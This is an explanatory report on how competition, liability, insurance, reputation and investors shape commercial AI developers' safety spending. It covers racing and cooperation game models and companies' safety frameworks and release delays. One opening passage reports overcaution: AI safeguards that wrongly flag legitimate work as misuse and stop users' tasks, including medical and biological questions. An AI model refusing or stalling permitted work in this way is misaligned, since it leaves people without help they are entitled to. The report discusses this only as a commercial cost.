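# Market incentives and AI safety: how competition, liability, reputation and investors act on commercial developers

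## Why would an AI company pay for safety, and why might it pay too little?

Market incentives for AI safety are the financial reasons, apart from a regulator's orders, that lead a company selling advanced AI to make its systems more or less safe. They come from rivals, customers, staff, investors, insurers, private auditors and people who sue after an accident. The subject draws on accident economics and liability law, which economists and lawyers developed for older dangers such as factory machines and cars. These incentives matter because AI companies still decide most safety questions themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary. A few jurisdictions had begun to turn some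 practices into legal requirements.

This section is about frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety measure is anything a developer does, at some expense or disadvantage to itself, to lower the chance or size of harm. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities, protecting its files from theft, funding research on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and holding back a release. Some safeguards can also lose a developer customers, who may switch to a competitor if false alarms interrupt their work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop a user's task. Anthropic meanwhile promised that its new models would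 interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

A seller has a commercial reason to avoid harming its customers. If an AI assistant gives a law firm invented citations, the firm complains, asks for a discount or leaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this incentive in a mathematical model of a supply chain. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the fee, chooses whether to add its own safety training, and competes for travellers. Tsoy assumes that the developer pays no damages and loses no reputation when the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, so only the agency suffers. The developer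 still invests in safety because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer chatbot.

The developer may still invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. It bears the whole cost of training a safer model but collects only part of the benefit, because bargaining splits the gain with the agencies. Together the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates its own fee and none pays for what the others gain. The agencies themselves generally invest more in safety than would maximise joint profit, because each hopes to take customers from the rest. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The result is therefore a guide to harm that reaches paying customers, but much of the harm people fear from AI would fall on people who never bought anything.

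When a cost falls on people outside a transaction and the company does not pay it, economists call it an externality. Pollution is the usual example. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images that someone generates with AI without the consent of the person shown. The user gets the images and the developer gets its fee, while the victim, who had no part in the transaction, suffers the psychological and social harm.

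The same division appears in the prospectus, the document for potential investors, that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 before offering its shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) observed that the prospectus covers rogue agents, lost jobs and catastrophe, but only as they might become a cost to Anthropic. He would like the company to publish a second statement about the harms to everyone else. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, has a stake in the proposal because he runs a register of such harms, and a prospectus is meant for investors, but his observation still holds. By default, a company's accounts include only the harms that someone can make it pay for.

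### Safety as a public good

Some of the benefits of safety spending go to people who did not pay for it, including a company's rivals. Much safety research is close to a public good, which one party can use without leaving less for others and whose provider cannot easily exclude anyone. Once a developer publishes a better way to detect that a model is lying, for example, every competitor can use it for free. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that this leads to chronic underinvestment, because each company bears the full cost of its research while competitors capture much of the benefit. His longer paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), adds that such research usually requires a large upfront investment, which is part of the standard case for public research grants.

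Companies will pay for some safety work without outside pressure because it also improves the product. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both less toxic and more pleasant to use. It is unclear whether such refinements will be enough for more capable systems, and Trout notes that many experts doubt it.

AI companies also share a reputation. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, public backlash and regulatory scrutiny held back nuclear power for a generation, including operators who had done nothing wrong. Trout expects that one AI company's disaster would likewise hurt them all. Each company benefits when the others are careful but would rather let them pay for it, which economists call free-riding. Trout now works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before he joined. The free-rider argument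 is standard economics and does not depend on his more hopeful view of what insurers can do.

### The company's choice as a formula

Suppose a developer is considering one safety measure for the coming year. The measure pays for itself if

**Δp × (s × H + B) > C + D**

Here Δp is the amount by which the safety measure lowers the probability of an accident. H is the harm the accident would do to other people, and s is the share of that harm the developer would have to pay for. B is the business the developer would lose after an accident. C is the price of the measure, and D is the revenue the developer loses because the measure delays a release. For society as a whole, the measure is worth taking if Δp × H is larger than C plus whatever people actually lose by waiting.

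An example with invented figures shows how far the two tests can diverge. Suppose the accident would do $10bn of harm, roughly what the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost worldwide by Trout's account, and a $30m measure would cut its yearly chance from 2% to 1%. The measure would prevent $100m of expected harm (1% of $10bn, the average over many such years), more than three times its cost, so society should want it.

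The developer counts only its own costs and savings. If it would have to pay for 20% of the harm, the measure saves it 1% of $2bn, or $20m, so it declines to spend $30m. If an accident would also cost it $2bn of business, the saving rises to 1% of $4bn, or $40m, and it adopts the measure. But if the extra testing also delays a release and the developer loses $50m of revenue to rivals, the full cost rises to $80m, which exceeds the $40m saving. The developer declines again, even though the measure would protect outsiders just as well.

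The developer loses that $50m, but most of it is a transfer between companies, because customers who would have bought from the developer buy from its rivals, whose revenue rises by about as much. Society loses the use of a better product for a few weeks or months, and in this example the measure is worthwhile to society unless that loss exceeds $70m. Some of the $2bn is a transfer too, since most customers who leave after an accident go to a competitor. The developer would adopt the measure despite the delay only if the share of harm it must pay for rose from 20% to more than 60%.

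Real decisions are less tidy, mainly because nobody knows Δp. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Managers may also misjudge the odds. Trout cites research finding that young organisations neglect rare and severe risks. He also suspects a winner's curse, in which the company most eager to race ahead underestimates the danger most.

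Dislike of uncertainty could have the opposite effect. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns spread, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that spread. A company with a high λ would pay more than the simple formula implies to avoid a rare but ruinous loss. However, Tomei and colleagues add that λ is low when enthusiasm for AI is high. E(X) is also a private return, so even a very cautious company ignores harm to outsiders unless something makes that harm affect its own returns.

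### Market failures in the *International AI Safety Report*

A market failure here is a gap between what companies have reason to spend on reducing risk and what would be best for society. Bengio and colleagues expect such a gap where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, each of which lowers s in the formula. For example, a million people who each lose a few dollars rarely sue, and a victim who cannot tell which model wrote a piece of malware does not know whom to sue.

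Legal liability is also uncertain, because responsibility for an AI system is divided among the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. Developers also keep much of their risk management information private, which makes it harder to trace an injury to a particular design choice. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing liability law is adequate, and they think the question gets harder as AI agents act with less human oversight.

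According to Bengio and colleagues, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Governments may face a similar choice between caution and competitiveness when they see AI as a source of economic and strategic strength and suspect that other countries are not restraining their own developers. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

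Much of this rests on theory and on evidence from other industries. The first edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It also noted that releasing risky models can damage users' trust and a company's reputation, which over time may give a developer more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. In the formula, this effect corresponds to a large B, though its actual size has to be measured.

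*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends on building the best models, and acknowledged that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. The company takes this trade-off between commercial success and safety seriously enough to disclose it, but the passage is not a forecast, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

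### Which term each instrument changes

Tomei and colleagues favour market instruments but do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. The instruments act at different points in the developer's decision.

| Instrument | Term | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | s | Victims make the developer pay for more of the harm |
| Insurance | s | The developer pays a premium now in place of uncertain damages later |
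| Reputation | B | Customers and staff leave after an accident |
| Investors and charters | B, D and sometimes H | Shareholders fear accidents but also want growth; a charter can oblige directors to consider outsiders |
| Agreements between rivals | D | If all delay together, none loses customers to the others |
| Private audits | Δp | Outsiders can check whether a measure works, and reward it |

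This report counts lawsuits as market incentives, although courts belong to the state, because private parties bring them after harm has occurred and no regulator prescribes how developers must prevent it. A safety rule specifies in advance which tests a developer must run, whereas tort law, under which victims can claim compensation for a wrong, leaves the developer to find the cheapest way of avoiding a claim.

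Insurance can raise or lower s. A developer whose insurer pays the damages has less to fear from an accident, unless its premium rises when it is careless. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so s shrinks for the worst accidents, whatever a court awards.

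Safety work can improve a company's reputation before anything has gone wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic shared a powerful new model only with a controlled group of industry partners, under the name Project Glasswing. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Fortune (2026) that the project was good brand-building as well as responsible safety work. A gain like that offsets part of C.

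A company's charter affects which interests its directors may consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, states that the company must also balance the interests of people its conduct materially affects. On paper, directors must therefore consider some of H even where no victim could win in court.

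Agreements can reduce D, the term that depends most directly on what other companies do. After reading the filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would slow its progress only together with the rest of the industry. The invented developer is in the same position. If it delayed alone, it would lose $50m to its rivals, so it declines to spend the $30m. If its rivals accept the same delay, it keeps most of that $50m and spends the $30m, even though what it would owe the victims has not changed.

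## Does competition make AI companies less careful?

The hypothetical developer turned down a $30m safety measure because the delay would have sent $50m of revenue to its rivals. Suppose it has only one rival, which is the same size and faces the same choice. If both companies take the measure, both release later and no customers switch. Each spends $30m and saves $40m in expected accident costs, so each is $10m better off than if neither had taken the measure. If only one company takes the measure, it still gains the $10m but loses $50m of revenue to its rival, a net loss of $40m.

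Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a company earns $50m by rushing and $10m by being careful. If the rival rushes, the company breaks even by rushing and loses $40m by being careful. So both rush, although each would have been $10m richer had both been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders lose most, because each safety measure skipped would have prevented $100m of expected harm.

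Many people in the industry see their position this way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 stating that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any developer from slowing down alone. The petition is good evidence of what insiders believe, but they may be wrong about the payoffs, which determine which game the companies are playing. The table shows one company's gain, in millions of dollars, relative to the outcome in which both companies rush.

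| Situation | Both careful | Careful alone | Rushes alone | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | +10 | −40 | +50 | 0 |
| Rushing alone costs an extra $45m | +10 | −40 | +5 | 0 |
| Courts charge 70% of the harm, up from 20% | +60 | +10 | +50 | 0 |

In the middle row, customers or courts compare a careless company with its careful rival and punish it for the difference. If a company is sure its rival will be careful, it prefers to be careful too, because care earns $10m and rushing earns $5m. But a company that is careful alone loses $40m, so it will rush if it doubts its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these figures, care is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is at least 89% likely to be careful. In the bottom row, the measure saves each company $90m, and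 care is the better choice whatever the rival does.

### The racing model

In these examples the companies ignore most of the harm because it falls on other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that a race can be dangerous even when the winner would lose everything it hoped to gain in a disaster. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

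1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

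A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount. It becomes slightly more likely to win, and a win is worth more to it the greater its enmity towards the others. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. The two effects balance at

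**safety level = μ / (e × n)**

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being reckless. More enmity makes a rival's victory more painful. A larger μ has the opposite effect, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Knowledge of where the teams stand usually adds to the danger. With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

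| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close runner-up. The strongest team always wins, but it must keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. If teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

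However, extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

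These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also leaves out courts, customers and regulators, and it ends after one race. But it does explain why fear of a disaster may not restrain a developer. If losing the race is nearly as bad for a company as a disaster, the company will accept a lot of danger to avoid losing.

### What makes rivals more likely to cooperate

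Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how companies might escape such a race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. A company should cooperate if

**p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d**

where p is the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. The other letters are the company's payoffs: a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it takes advantage of a cooperating rival, and d if neither cooperates. Each of the five letters gives one factor that makes cooperation more likely:

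- High trust (a larger p): the company expects its rival to be careful.
- Shared upside (a larger a): both gain more when both are careful.
- Low exposure (a larger b): a company that is careful alone loses less.
- Low advantage (a smaller c): rushing past a careful rival earns less.
- Shared downside (a smaller d): a world in which everyone rushes is worse for the companies themselves.

In the first table, the $45m penalty lowers c from $50m to $5m. This makes cooperation possible, but it still takes a great deal of trust because a company that is careful alone loses $40m (b). Insuring careful companies against lost sales would reduce that loss. If the loss fell to $5m, a company would need to be only 50% sure that its rival would also be careful.

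If one company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has reason to trust it in return, and suspicion spreads in the same way. Repeated dealings encourage cooperation because a company that cheats can expect retaliation. A prisoner's dilemma played many times can therefore come to resemble a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does. But if AI progress came in one sudden leap that left the leader years ahead, its rivals might have no later chance to retaliate.

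Drug companies also want to be first to market, and Askell and colleagues ask why those companies do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures. Competition that leaves companies worse off can also benefit the public. In a price war, for example, each company would be better off if all of them stopped, but customers benefit from the lower prices.

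Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, while OpenAI, in its summary of the 2019 paper, recommends more transparency as a way to build trust. These positions seem to conflict, but they concern different information. A company has reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, and less reason to if it knows the rival spends heavily on safety. But a company can't easily reveal one kind of information without the other. A developer that publishes thorough safety tests of a new model, for example, also shows its competitors what the model can do.

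Some proposals would change the payoffs directly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of mathematical models of society, mentions shared safety benchmarks and a "Windfall Clause", under which companies would share extraordinary AI profits widely. Winning would be less urgent because the winner would keep less of the profit. The review leaves open when such schemes reduce competitive pressure in practice.

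### Voluntary pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies companies that can punish a broken promise. In its evolutionary model, companies copy whichever strategy has earned others more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Two companies race towards a large prize. An unsafe company moves faster by skipping the precautions that a safe one pays for, but if it wins, it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

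If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of a setback. Below about 33%, the two companies together earn more if both are unsafe, because the benefit of reaching the prize sooner outweighs the risk. Above about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without intervention. Between these figures, both would earn more if both were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. A rule that punishes all unsafe development helps in this middle range, but below 33% it suppresses risk-taking that benefits both companies. A regulator might not know which range applies until it is too late.

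Han and colleagues therefore let companies choose whether to make a pledge. The pledge binds only if both sign. If a company signs and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, but a company that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the promise to anyone else who pledges, race against anyone who refuses, and punish cheats. When the risk is low, companies that openly decline to pledge do best, and when it is high, most companies are safe without a pledge.

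The scheme depends on punishment that slows a cheat much more than it slows the punisher. It worked well when a company gave up 0.3 units of its own speed to take a full unit from a cheat. When the punisher lost as much speed as the cheat, some companies signed the pledge and then broke it. Real developers have no obvious way to slow a rival down, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation or relying on legal contracts. Their model also counts only what the racing companies earn. If it included harm to outsiders, unsafe development would be desirable in a narrower range of conditions, and letting companies stay out of the pledge would look less attractive.

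*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of related models, adds that the conflict weakens when some racers are far more connected and influential than others. It is unclear whether that describes a market with a handful of frontier developers.

People in an experimental version of the race behaved partly as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants as rival companies. Each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The leader at the end won a prize. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

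The researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would be more careful than others, but neither prediction held. When they searched the data for other patterns, they found that participants tended to make unsafe choices after their opponents did. For someone who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Falling behind was also associated with unsafe choices. Despite the paper's title, this result is less secure, because it was statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not in another.

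Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not establish cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been on their own.

### When business customers compete

Tsoy finds that competing business customers spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, which is more hopeful, at least for one part of the market. To a travel agency, chatbot accidents are in effect a cost on every booking. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking bookings from other agencies. Those bookings are a gain for the agency but not for the agencies as a group. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes, Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency gains about 2.3 times as much from lowering its own accident costs as the industry does.

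Tsoy compares the agencies with a group that coordinates its spending, so the result does not show that fiercer competition always brings more safety. When services become more alike, price competition shrinks profits, and each agency has less to protect. In a market of five agencies, on a scale from 0 (unrelated services) to 1 (identical services), an agency's reward for safety work falls by about 42% as similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. It starts to recover only above roughly 0.8, and then only slightly.

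The developer gains from having many customers because one improvement to its model serves them all. But it has to bargain for its reward. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as each agency, it collects half of the net benefit its safety work brings them and pays the whole cost. If it charges by the amount of text processed, it collects still less, because such fees also make each booking more expensive and reduce sales. (Tsoy notes that an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety rules can backfire, did not include competition among the customers.)

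Tsoy also considers several competing developers. If switching is costly for customers, adding developers lowers fees but doesn't change safety spending. This differs from the racing model, where more teams usually mean more danger, because no developer in Tsoy's market gains by releasing first. Tsoy's model omits D, the revenue lost through delay, as well as catastrophic risks.

### Which assumptions fit frontier AI?

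The models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether safety is part of a product's quality. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, while in Tsoy's, extra safety work never makes an AI model less useful. Each assumption holds for some safety measures. Training on human ratings also improves the product, but false alarms from safety measures annoy customers, and customers wouldn't notice any benefit from an extra month of testing for a rare catastrophic failure. Competition could therefore make the same company more careful about invented legal citations and less careful about catastrophe.

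Even ordinary safety helps sell a product only if buyers can recognise it. Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot adjust what they are willing to pay. Customers would eventually learn from seeing which products cause accidents, but that is a poor way to learn when the harm is severe or irreversible.

The racing models also depend on a large reward for coming first. Askell and colleagues doubt that one always exists, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and will know more about the market and the rules. AI development may also have no end point. In an endless race, each company still wants to stay ahead, and the pressure is strongest when competitors are close. Axios reported in July 2026 that open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with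 the leading American models. A smaller lead makes it less likely that one winner will take everything, but it also makes it harder for the leaders to slow down.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance about where they stood in the race, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now know much more. They can test each other's released models. They see less of what a rival is keeping back, though Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of an unreleased model in April 2026. In the racing model, this move from ignorance towards public knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

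In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% if companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses.

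These figures are better evidence of how worried informed people are than of whether competition makes companies less careful. The definition the experts received already described a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so nobody asked them whether competition has that effect. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Specialists also often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. When all the experts could name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The panel is also not wholly separate from the theory, because Han is one of the study's many co-authors, a large number of whom took part as experts.

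The experts estimated that pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by companies and governments would reduce the risk from competitive dynamics to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether the experts consider racing unusually easy to curb or whether the drop was large because the initial estimate was high.

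## Do AI companies keep their safety promises when rivals press them?

The developer in the earlier examples reconsidered its $30m safety measure every time the figures changed. Real companies can try to make such decisions in advance by publishing a safety framework, a policy covering the risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The promise matters most when keeping it would mean losing business.

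Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. It promised to pause development if it could not add them in time. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with a framework by early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

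### What companies promise if a rival is careless

When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. By the framework's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

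OpenAI presents the clause as a response to shifts among frontier developers. The argument for it rests on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already available. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI loses customers and protects few people by blocking the same help in its own. But if every company reasons this way, they can follow one another in weakening their safeguards by small steps, each of which adds little to the overall risk. The fourth condition does not prevent this, because a company that keeps its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of its least careful rival still weakens them when the rival does. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision objected to this clause. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement. OpenAI (2026) still described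 the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's safety policy had an escape clause from the beginning. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers believed the promise to pause was unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

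Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

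Anthropic's main reason is the race described in the previous section. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened. Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

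Anthropic also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. One is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies did not establish that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Another reason is that no company could put some safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security, against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

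Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions, which it lists in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction | Yes, until it has caught up |
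| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The first promise may seldom apply, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. "Highly capable" is also a high bar. Williams and Freund explain that it means a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. The second promise, like the stag hunt in the previous section, requires great confidence in rivals, since one careless competitor would release the company from it. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival,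 which is the case people worry about most.

### Scores for an older set of promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a rubric to grade 16 companies' public disclosures for evidence that they had kept eight promises the White House first obtained from AI companies in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score for that promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

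A company may score low because it published little, as well as because it failed to act. One that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and companies have some reason to keep their security arrangements private. The study also cannot show whether competition caused the low scores. The result on model weights fits the argument that companies underinvest in measures customers cannot see, but a company might equally have let a vague promise lapse because nobody was checking.

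### Two occasions when Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It shared the model with partners through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found public evidence of a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

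On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It had therefore held its most capable class of model back from general sale for about two months. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost by waiting. Anthropic went on selling its older models, and if Mythos Preview was well ahead of rivals' models, few customers had a better product to switch to. A company with a comfortable lead can delay a release at little risk, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves when a rival is close.

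The delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 is a better test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for laws to slow AI development and said the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

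Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new AI model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait gives staff time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of more than 60 days. Rojas also lists other costly steps. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model until it had tested the model further.

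Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as "first steps" towards following the rules he proposes, and hopes to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic does so, it will find them easier to drop.

The delay sets Anthropic back by somewhat less than its full length, because smaller-scale research continues and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, though far from all. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even a year with a complete six-week stop would include 46 weeks of work, yielding as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace.

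Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The question is reasonable, since Anthropic had released two new models on November 9. Another commenter replied that faking the pause would be a large risk for Anthropic, because an employee could expose it.

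### Did an accident at one company change the others?

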